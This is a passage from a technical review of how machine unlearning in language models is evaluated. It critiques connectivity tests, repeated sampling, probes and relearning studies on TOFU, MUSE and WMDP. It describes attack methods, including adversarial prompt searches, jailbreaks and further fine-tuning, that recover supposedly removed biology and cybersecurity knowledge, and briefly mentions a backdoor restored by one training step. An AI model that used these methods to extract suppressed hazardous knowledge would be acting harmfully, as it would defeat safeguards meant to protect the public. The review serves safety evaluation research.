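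A smooth path did not guarantee good unlearning. NPO and SimNPO gave smooth paths between well-unlearned models on MUSE, but gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth paths between poorly unlearned ones. Barriers also shrank as models and forget sets grew. The largest barrier was 18.1 for a 1-billion-parameter model with a forget set of 1% of the data, and zero for an 8-billion-parameter model with a forget set of 10%. Cheng and Amiri report that this smoothness came with worse unlearning. In a separate comparison, the largest barrier was 10.3 for an easy forget set and 18.5 for a hard one. A smooth path may therefore mean that the task was easy or that unlearning did little.

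Whether a path looks flat can depend on the measure. On the news articles in MUSE, one path between two RMU models was fairly flat on verbatim memorisation and on knowledge of both the forgotten and the retained articles. Privacy leakage along the same path ranged from about +100 to −100. The original model also scored close to −100, so at some points on the path the articles looked about as much like training data as they had before unlearning. Privacy leakage is noisy, but much of the noise comes from the choice of evaluation texts, which would affect every point on the path alike. A plot of UE alone might not show variation this large.

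Cheng and Amiri also averaged five models on a path, the two at its ends and three from between them. On WMDP, where chance level is 25%, this lowered accuracy on the forget questions from 24.1% for NPO to 21.5%, which they count as an improvement. On the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, a model that guessed at random would score within about two points of 25% in 95% of cases. An accuracy of 21.5% therefore suggests a systematic pattern in the answers, such as choosing one letter whenever the model can't answer, and is no stronger evidence of lost knowledge than an accuracy of 25%.

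### Lines between different methods

Cheng and Amiri judge whether unlearning methods work alike by examining straight lines in weight space between models unlearned with different methods. Forget-set measures changed smoothly along the lines from gradient ascent to every other method, and Cheng and Amiri infer that all the methods handle the forget set through similar mechanisms. NPO and SimNPO were similar in what they retained but differed on the forgotten knowledge, and both differed from gradient difference.

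These conclusions do not fit together well. If gradient ascent matched both NPO and SimNPO in how it handled the forget set, those two methods should also match each other. A simpler explanation is that gradient ascent often wrecks the model. A line from a wrecked model, which scores zero on everything, to another low-scoring model can be smooth even if the two models share no mechanism.

### Lines to the original and retrained models

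Cheng and Amiri found that little changed at first along the line from the original model to an unlearned one, and that strong forgetting began only near certain points. On MUSE, verbatim memorisation fell before knowledge memorisation. They describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later.

The verbatim score does fall first, but the tests themselves may explain why. To continue a passage from a Harry Potter novel word for word, a model has to get dozens of tokens right in a row, and one early mistake can lead to more. Naming Harry's aunt takes only a few tokens. A weakening that affected every token equally would therefore lower the verbatim score first. Both scores also depend on what the model outputs, so the later fall in factual recall could come from stronger suppression rather than lost knowledge.

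Cheng and Amiri also interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned models and a retrained one, which is closer to a test of removal. For most methods, forgetting measures did not change smoothly along the line, even when the two models had similar utility. NPO was the only exception among the methods tested on TOFU. They conclude that approximate unlearning usually reaches its scores by a different mechanism than retraining. On TOFU, the retrained model starts from the same pretrained weights as the unlearned one, so separate pretraining can't explain the lack of a smooth connection.

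The result for NPO shows that a smooth line to the retrained model proves little about whether unlearning removed the knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) further trained TOFU models with 1 billion parameters on texts from the retain set alone. The NPO model's score on a measure of how much forgotten text it reproduces rose from 0.126 to 0.215, while the retrained model's score stayed at about 0.06. Cheng and Amiri tested different models, but if the result holds for theirs, a model can be linearly connected to one that never learned the facts and still retain those facts.

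Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found a clearer pattern in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made a classifier unlearn unusual pictures of aeroplanes and compared it with one retrained without those pictures. There was a barrier on the line between the original classifier and the retrained one, although both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and a classifier that had unlearned the pictures through SCRUB. Further training on other pictures then raised the SCRUB classifier's accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes from around 50% to nearly 100%, but hardly changed the retrained classifier's accuracy.

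Even in this setting, a barrier did not guarantee removal. One method produced a larger barrier than the others but resisted further training less well than methods that moved the weights a long way. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicts this resistance better than connectivity does.

In language models too, the distance the weights move does not reliably indicate how well unlearning withstands further training. In a 3-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that a pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero, moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO did. After further training, the pruned model still regained about twice as much of the forgotten text on average as the NPO model. Where the weights change seems to matter more than how far they move.

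### A stronger test

TOFU would suit a better version of the test because retraining on it takes little compute. A researcher could first fine-tune two models without the data to be forgotten, using different random seeds, and measure the line between them to see how flat such a line normally is. The researcher could then measure the lines from one of these retrained models to the coreset-unlearned model and to the full-set-unlearned model. Each plot should show utility, privacy leakage and results on questions in several formats as well as the usual forgetting score.

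Testing linear connectivity with a model pretrained from scratch without the forget set would first require adjusting for neuron order. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons, so a loss barrier between them might reflect only that order. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that, after adjusting for such symmetries, straight low-loss paths can join independently trained language models with up to a billion parameters.

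The researcher should also measure recovery along the line. At each point, one would copy the model, train the copy briefly on retain-set text and then ask for the forgotten names. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Share of the retrained model's weights | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten names given before further training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
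| Forgotten names given after further training | 80% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 0% |

The second row shows that the unlearned model had only suppressed the names, even though the first row looks like perfect connectivity to a model that never knew them. Measuring recovery at the two ends of the line would be enough to establish this, so the recovery measurement matters more than the line for detecting suppression.

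Averaging the weights of the unlearned and retrained models could reveal knowledge that neither model shows on its own. Suppose both models fail to output a name, even after further training, but a model halfway between them outputs it. The retrained model was never trained on the name, so the knowledge must have come from the unlearned model's weights, and averaging must have weakened whatever kept it hidden. If no model along the line between them output the name, that would prove much less, because averaging can also destroy a fact that the unlearned model still contains.

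## Recovering answers by adversarial prompts, repeated sampling and further training

The most direct way to test whether an unlearned model still holds an answer is to try to recover it. If the attempt succeeds and the test did not supply the answer, the model must have kept the knowledge. A failed attempt does not show that the knowledge is gone, because another test might recover it.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with postcodes and other private details, trained a model to memorise the details, and then made it unlearn some of them. Storing the weights at lower precision, which had restored forgotten knowledge in earlier research, recovered little. But after gradient ascent with a retain loss, the model's token probabilities revealed up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes, because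 unlearning had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out. The postcode format allows about 17.6 million combinations, so luck can't explain this. A model retrained without these postcodes would not be expected to rank the correct characters last.

### Adversarial prompts

Pal and colleagues measured jailbreak robustness, which is higher when adversarial prompts recover less of the forgotten knowledge. They tested Zephyr models that had unlearned biology with RMU, using an automated method from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The method searches for text to put before a question that makes the model more likely to answer it. Before unlearning, UE was 35.35.

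| Forget set | UE before the attack | UE after the attack | Share of lost accuracy that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 documents | 69.46 | 47.71 | 64% |
| Random 10% | 72.43 | 53.39 | 51% |
| Random 5% | 72.03 | 51.29 | 57% |

The last column compares the drop in UE with what unlearning had achieved. For the full set, it is

$$\frac{69.46 - 47.71}{69.46 - 35.35} = \frac{21.75}{34.11} \approx 64\%$$

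Pal and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of model are about equally robust, and take this as evidence that the coreset-unlearned models are faithful to the full-set-unlearned model. Equal robustness is reasonable evidence that the models are alike, but not that any of them has lost the knowledge, because the attack reversed more than half of the unlearning in every row.

The figures can't establish that the subsets are more robust than the full set, though they look slightly more robust. The standard deviations after the attack are 0.02 and 0.03, around a sixtieth of those before it, so they are probably written as fractions, while the rest of the table uses percentage points. That would make them 2 and 3 points. The table gives no standard deviation for the full-set model.

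A more serious doubt is whether the recovered accuracy reflects knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, a UE of 54. After the attack, accuracy was 46.6% for the model unlearned with 10% of the documents and 52.3% for the model unlearned with the full set. A model that knew no biology but could still compare the four options might do nearly as well. RMU disrupts the model's processing of the whole question, so it would take away the ability to compare options along with any knowledge of biology, and an attack that reversed the disruption would restore both.

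The attack therefore shows that much of the disruption is reversible, but not how much biology knowledge the model retains. O'Brien and colleagues made a harder version of the test by dropping every question that three language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273. Running the attack on those questions would give a better estimate of the retained knowledge.

A failed jailbreak is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody can try every possible prompt. RMU held up well against many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts.

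### Asking the same question many times

Benchmarks usually have the model pick the most probable token at each step, so it gives the same answer every time. Deployed models generally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and an answer with a probability of 1% will then turn up sooner or later. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk. If S₁ to S_k are scores between 0 and 1 for how fully each of k sampled answers reveals the forgotten fact, then

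$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

which is the expected score of the most revealing answer. If an answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, and each one leaks with probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is about 0.72.

Taking the best of exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate n = 200 answers and average over every possible selection of k. If c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

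$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The table gives their results for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to forget 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU. A language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Two-level NPO treats forgetting and retention as nested optimisation problems.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
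| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Two-level NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The second row shows that the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, still "leaks" on 62% of the questions when it has 128 tries. This weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' reading of the rising scores as proof that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The retrained model can guess a plausible genre or profession, and the judge may also accept some wrong answers. On the news benchmark, the retrained model correctly gave 669 as the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, within 64 attempts.

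Only leakage above the retrained model's level is evidence of surviving knowledge. For NPO, this excess is 0.206 − 0.169 = 0.037 with one sampled answer (k = 1), or 31% of the original model's excess, and the share rises to 47% at k = 128. Repeated sampling therefore exposes more surviving knowledge than a single answer does, though much less than one would infer from the raw scores. For gradient difference, the share is 77% at k = 1 and 81% at k = 128, so a single answer was already enough to detect the surviving knowledge.

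Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once the model samples the first token of the forgotten answer, it assigns high probability to the rest. Yoon and colleagues similarly found that a model completes a forgotten name when someone supplies the start of the sentence. In both cases, unlearning has mainly made the model less likely to start the answer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant however many answers they drew.

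The last row of the table is suspicious for the opposite reason, because the score is too low. RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again. After 128 tries it scores 0.041, whereas a model that knows nothing about these authors scores 0.622. Either the model now gives answers that contain no real guess, or it has learned to avoid the correct answer. A model that had never learned the facts would do neither, although this result might fully satisfy a developer who only wants to keep the facts out of the output.

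A high leak@k score also doesn't mean that a user could identify the leaked answer. The researcher finds the most revealing of 128 answers by comparing them with the correct one, which a user doesn't have. If the model gives 669 once among a hundred other route numbers, the user has learned almost nothing. The leak becomes useful when the correct answer appears clearly more often than the wrong ones, but leak@k doesn't measure this because it keeps only the highest score.

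The measure hardly works on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed afresh among four options each time would be right at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. RMU's score on the WMDP biology questions rose with k, as it would for a model that was guessing. NPO's score stayed at 26% for every k, which suggests that the model gives the same letter each time. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it in more than 90% of cases. They also removed the options and had a language model judge the written answers. RMU leaked more as k rose when sampling was highly random, while NPO produced gibberish and leaked nothing. This doesn't show that the NPO model lacks the knowledge, because a model that can only produce gibberish would leak nothing whatever its weights contain.

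### Further training on something else

The attacks described so far do not change the model's weights. In a relearning test, a researcher trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the knowledge returns. Pal and colleagues ran this test on models that had unlearned biology or cybersecurity with NPO, training them on up to 600 examples from either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or AG News, a collection of news stories.

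UE fell as training continued. School mathematics doesn't teach biology, so the recovered accuracy must come from something the model already had, whether knowledge or exam technique. In some cases, models that had unlearned from a coreset relearned faster and further than those that had unlearned from the full set, most clearly when models that had unlearned biology were trained on mathematics.

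Pal and colleagues suggest that further training overcomes the unlearning when it uses more examples than the coreset contains. But unlearning used as many documents, counting repeats, with the coreset as with the full set. A likelier explanation may be that training repeatedly on 30 documents produces a narrower change, which is easier to disturb. Either way, two models with the same UE can differ in how firmly they suppress the knowledge. The jailbreak test found no such difference, but it used RMU models, so the contrast could come from either the attack or the unlearning method.

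### Training on some facts and testing on others

In Deeb and Roger's relearning test, a model first unlearns a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the birth years of randomly generated people. They then split the facts into two groups, T and V, train the unlearned model on T, and test it on V. If the model now gets V right, it can't have inferred the answers from T, so training on T must have undone a general tendency to suppress such facts.

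The test rests on a strict definition of removal. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the information is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning would have come out the same, apart from random variation, if the fact had been different.

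Each group V had 157 questions and each T had 628. Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences but did the further training and testing with multiple-choice questions. They expressed the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This held for RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, with settings that lowered accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. RMU settings strong enough to cut accuracy on retained questions to 25% still left most of the unlearned historical dates recoverable.

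The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6% under attack. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the attack recovers 81% of the original model's advantage over chance.

The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. Deeb and Roger gave the same training on T to a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a model that knew none would therefore have a recovery rate of a little over 31%, so even 35% would be only slightly above that baseline.

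Deeb and Roger infer that facts learned by fine-tuning may be easier to unlearn, so benchmarks that use them may overstate how well a method works. TOFU is such a benchmark, but Yoon and colleagues recovered TOFU names after gradient ascent by further training on questions in the same sentence pattern. Deeb and Roger's further training used a different format from the unlearned sentences, which may be why it recovered so little here. Their low figure is therefore weak evidence that the birthdays were gone.

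### Whether further training teaches the answers

In some relearning tests, the training itself may put the knowledge back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trains unlearned TOFU models on the forget set, so even a model with no trace of that knowledge would acquire it. The paper can therefore compare only how fast the models learn. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the answers rapidly, those unlearned with the paper's own method did so more slowly, and the retrained model was the most resistant. The gap between an unlearned model and the retrained one is informative because both receive the same training.

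In relearning tests from *BLUR* (2025), the benchmark that includes the altered examination questions, models recovered more when the training texts overlapped more with the forget set. This may be because closely related texts are better at undoing the suppression, or because they contain more of the answers. Running the same tests on a model retrained from scratch without the forget set would distinguish between these explanations.

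Deeb and Roger answered the objection for the birthdays by showing that training on T taught a model that didn't know the facts almost nothing about V. Their safeguard for the other datasets was weaker. They removed WMDP questions that shared information and grouped MMLU subjects so that the groups overlapped little, but some information may still leak between questions.

Deeb and Roger also ran the opposite check, on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays while keeping the later half of its layers fixed, then unlearned some of them while keeping the earlier half fixed, so the unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the facts. The model also had to remember other people's birthdays, so it had to hide facts person by person. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after training on T. The test can therefore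 detect suppression even when it is quite selective. They still expect it to miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### Models that resist relearning

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with newer methods. One method, MLP Breaking, changes the output of the feed-forward blocks on forget-set text until it is perpendicular to the original output. The table gives accuracy on V for historical dates and for a filtered set of WMDP cybersecurity questions. "With both filters" refers to two additions that Xiao and colleagues explain using the geometry of the hidden states.

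| Method | Dates, after unlearning | Dates, after training on T | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after training on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with both filters | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with both filters | 25.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Ordinary RMU lost nearly all of its unlearning effect. MLP Breaking with both filters kept most of its effect, and its MMLU accuracy was 63.8 or 64.7, compared with 65.1 for the original model.

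The explanation builds on the finding of Sondej, Yang and Mahdi that existing methods make much of their change in the directions where hidden states vary most across the forget set. According to Xiao and colleagues, further training reverses exactly this part of the change, often by more than 90%. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction k that training reverses:

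$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - \exp\left(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r\right)$$

Here σ_k² is the variance of the hidden states in that direction, T_r is the number of further training steps and c is a constant. When training has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Both filters confine unlearning to the low-variance directions, one by removing the high-variance directions from the gradient and the other by removing them from the loss.

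This may also connect the coreset effect with relearning. If a few documents are enough to find the high-variance directions, training on almost any related text may undo the change in those directions.

The result is slower recovery, which is a real improvement. But the formula is a reason not to call it removal, because a hundred times as many steps would also reverse 90% of the change in the low-variance direction. Xiao and colleagues also argue that training can't reliably rebuild these directions even in the long run, because the gradients along them cancel out across examples. Their experiments tested a limited amount of training, and they leave jailbreaks and reduced weight precision to later research.

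Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report similar resistance to recovery for a method that trains the model to answer "No idea". They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of up to 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions placed before them. By this standard, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered none of the forget-set questions from their own dataset of little-known facts. Further training on other topics, on the retain set or on part of the forget set recovered little. This scoring is much stricter than asking one question per fact, and raised the measured accuracy of other unlearned models by as much as 43%. However, a model trained to say "No idea" could fail these questions whether or not it still held the facts.

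A model can also resist relearning because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on WMDP in 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, since brief training on a few facts doesn't repair a broken model. A relearning result therefore needs an accompanying utility score, measured before the further training.

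### Models that never learned the material

WMDP has no retrained model, but O'Brien and colleagues trained close substitutes. They removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their two filters dropped any document with two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. The models trained on the filtered data did about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

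O'Brien and colleagues compared these filtered models with an unfiltered model that had undergone circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its hidden states on forget-set text become perpendicular to the original ones. The two approaches scored similarly on ordinary questions. The researchers then trained all the models further on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

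The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the topic itself. This is the best available answer to the objection that further training teaches models the knowledge rather than recovering it. The filtered models lacked the knowledge and learned little from all that text, so a model that recovers within a few hundred steps was probably not learning it for the first time. The comparison isn't exact, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't test RMU or NPO, and their models are weaker than most of those in unlearning research.

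Another of their tests separates ignorance from suppression by putting a passage containing the answer before the question. A model that has never read the Harry Potter novels should be able to name Harry's aunt if the passage says she is called Petunia. The filtered models did well on such questions, but the models with circuit breaking still did badly. Lack of knowledge can't explain that failure, so those models must have been reacting to the topic. After further training, every model could use the passages.

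Tests on the filtered models also exposed a weakness in the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues altered the models' hidden states to produce right answers on 32 questions, then tested the models on other questions. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but the attack did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They therefore suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice questions. Some knowledge may have slipped through the filter, but in a model that never had the knowledge, such a rise would be a false alarm. The jailbreak results on RMU include no comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

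### Why output scores cannot prove removal

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score computed from a model's outputs can establish removal. Take any model g that passes a test, perhaps even a retrained one. Let h(x) be the hidden features that the original model computes for an input x. One can build a new model

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + w\,h(x), \qquad w = 0$$

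which computes all the original features and then multiplies them by zero. Its outputs match g's on every input, so it gets the same score on any test of outputs, but everything the original model knew is still in its weights. A simple case is an image classifier that has to forget the digit 3. Deleting the output for "3" brings accuracy on that digit to zero and leaves every hidden layer as it was.

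The proof also applies to jailbreaks and leak@k, because they examine only outputs. Either can show that a model still holds a fact, but no number of failed prompts or samples can show that it doesn't. The constructed model is artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish that real unlearning methods produce anything like it, but it does mean that anyone who infers removal from a score has to justify that inference.

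Further training depends on a model's internals as well as its outputs, so it can sometimes detect what, by the theorem, tests of outputs alone cannot. The derivative of w·h(x) with respect to w is h(x), which is generally not zero, so training can raise w and reconnect the old features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with a planted backdoor, though they did not test language models. Editing the last layer lowered the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. One training step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger brought it back to between 76% and 100%. The same step left the rate at 1% to 2% in a classifier that had never had the backdoor, so those 8 images had not taught the backdoor to the edited classifiers.

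Even further training can miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Suppose the old features pass through two weights in a row, a and b, and both are zero. Their contribution to the output is a·b·h(x), and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,(a\,b\,h) = b\,h = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,(a\,b\,h) = a\,h = 0$$

Gradient training would never change either weight, so the model would pass every relearning test while still computing h(x) for each input. Someone reading its hidden states could find the features.

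## Traces of the knowledge inside the network

Researchers use probes to look for knowledge that output tests and further training can miss. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, a researcher can record an unlearned model's hidden states as it processes questions about the birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors, then train a probe to predict the birthplaces from those states.

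### Keeping the probe from learning the answer

A probe can predict the right answer even when the model doesn't know it. A question about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti contains his name, so the hidden states identify him even in a model that never learned anything about him. A probe trained on the right answers can memorise which birthplace goes with which name. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a powerful enough probe recovers any property computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a control.

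One precaution is to test the probe on facts that were not in its training data. Another is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, for instance by assigning each Harry Potter character a random colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

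$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe correctly predicts 90% of the characters' Hogwarts houses and 85% of the colours randomly assigned to them as a control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. Selectivity is an imperfect measure because control-task accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights.

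For unlearning, the most useful control is the same probe on a model retrained without the forgotten data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used this control with image classifiers made to forget one of ten classes. A linear probe identified the forgotten class with 98.2% accuracy in the original classifier and 45.1% in the retrained one, where general visual features still helped the probe. Four unlearned classifiers almost never predicted the class, but probes on them scored between 70% and 83%. The unlearned classifiers therefore kept between 47% and 72% of the original classifier's advantage over the retrained one.

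A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe could not find the information at the layer tested.

### Reading answers from earlier layers

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (September 2026) tested unlearned language models with probes that generate whole answers. Each probe starts as a copy of the matrix that turns the model's final hidden states into logits. They attached each probe to one layer, trained it on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%.

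| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | More correct answers than in the output, for almost all methods |
| MUSE, news | Llama 2, 7 billion | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Verbatim text at several layers; in the last layers, more facts than in the output |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr, 7 billion | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Substantial content, even where the output score was almost zero |

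One news question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. Probes also gave 2005 for two other models that answered wrongly.

The amount of knowledge recovered depended on the kind of probe. Li and colleagues had found little knowledge in RMU models using linear probes on multiple-choice questions. On WMDP, RMU had lower multiple-choice accuracy than NPO (31.2% compared with 42.5%), but the answer-writing probes recovered more knowledge from RMU than from NPO.

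Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that output and hidden states can come apart. Let W be the matrix that produces the logits and v a direction in the hidden state. If moving along v raises every logit by the same amount, the softmax function cancels the change, so information stored along v doesn't affect the output. If ε measures how unevenly a step along v changes the logits, they show that

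$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

S is the right answer, C is the text so far, Z is the next token in the output, and R is the hidden state. μ_S is the average position along v for a given answer, N(μ_S) measures how widely these positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. When ε = 0, the output gives no further information about the answer, however much the hidden state contains.

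But I(S;R), the mutual information between the hidden state and the answer, can be high even in a model that never learned the fact. The hidden state identifies the question, and each question has one right answer, so the state carries information about the answer just as the question itself does. The theorem therefore does not distinguish knowing the answer from recognizing the question.

The experiments have a related weakness, because they include neither random labels nor a retrained model. On TOFU, the probe's training and test questions are about the same authors, so learning some answers may help it guess others. On the news articles, Pal and colleagues' retrained model scored 33 on the knowledge questions without a probe. The recovered year is unlikely to be a lucky guess, but it is only one example. TOFU and MUSE both provide for a retrained model, so that comparison would be easy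 to make.

### Training a model against probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues' remedy is Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes on four layers to recover the forget set as well as they can, and trains the model to make those probes fail:

$$\min_\theta\;\left[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\right]$$

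The first two terms are the NPO forget loss and the retain loss. The third is the total loss of the best probes, φ*. It is subtracted, so the model's loss falls when the probes do badly. The table gives results on the news articles. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

| Measure | Before unlearning | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memorisation | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
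| Verbatim memorisation after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Knowledge memorisation | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Knowledge memorisation after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Utility | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

PARS reduces recovery without further loss of utility, but by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives reductions of 61% and 19% relative to SAM after relearning, but the scores in the table give 35% and 10%. The summary also describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, although the PARS model still gave 13.0% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 18.6% for NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4%.

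On a variant of Min-K% Prob, the PARS model scored −104.6 on TOFU's forget set, while every other model scored between −1.8 and −6.3. The paper treats lower scores as better, but without a retrained model for comparison, such an extreme score may mean that unlearning went too far, as a large positive privacy score does on MUSE.

Training a model against a probe can also defeat the probe without removing the information. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish texts a model had memorised, such as software licences, from paraphrases it hadn't. They then trained a small model to hide the difference. At the deepest layer, a new probe's accuracy fell to 0%. The information was still there, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct. A probe that had no information would score about 50%.

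### Neurons that block an answer

Probes show what someone can read from a hidden state, but not how unlearning changed the model's answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied this by estimating the influence of individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers computed in the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. If a neuron has the value h and the model gives the right answer the probability P, the neuron's attribution is

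$$A = h\times\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

If h is 2 and P rises by 0.05 for each unit increase in h, the attribution is 0.1. A neuron with a positive attribution supports the answer, and one with a negative attribution works against it. Erasing a fact should weaken the neurons that support it. If unlearning instead strengthens neurons that work against the fact, the original support may still be there. Yang and colleagues call neurons that take on this blocking role "spurious unlearning neurons."

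The experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and FaithUn, a set of multiple-choice questions about celebrities. For most unlearning methods tested, negative influence grew more than positive influence fell. After unlearning with gradient difference, the neurons that blocked the knowledge were mainly in the parts of the attention mechanism that determine which earlier tokens the model uses.

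Part of this pattern could come from measuring influence on probabilities. When two answers compete, a small change in the difference between their logits changes the probability p of the right one by p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and 0.21 at p = 0.3, so lowering p from 0.95 to 0.3 would make every attribution, positive or negative, about 4.4 times as large even if each neuron affected the logits as before. Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that positive attributions also grew after gradient difference, as this calculation predicts. Measuring influence on the difference between logits would avoid the problem.

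Yang and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further, either on part of the forget set or on 1,000 unrelated instructions, and tested them on forgotten questions left out of this training. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during the training, in per cent. SSIUU is their own method.

| Method | Trained on 10% of the forget set | Trained on 30% | Trained on unrelated instructions |
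|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
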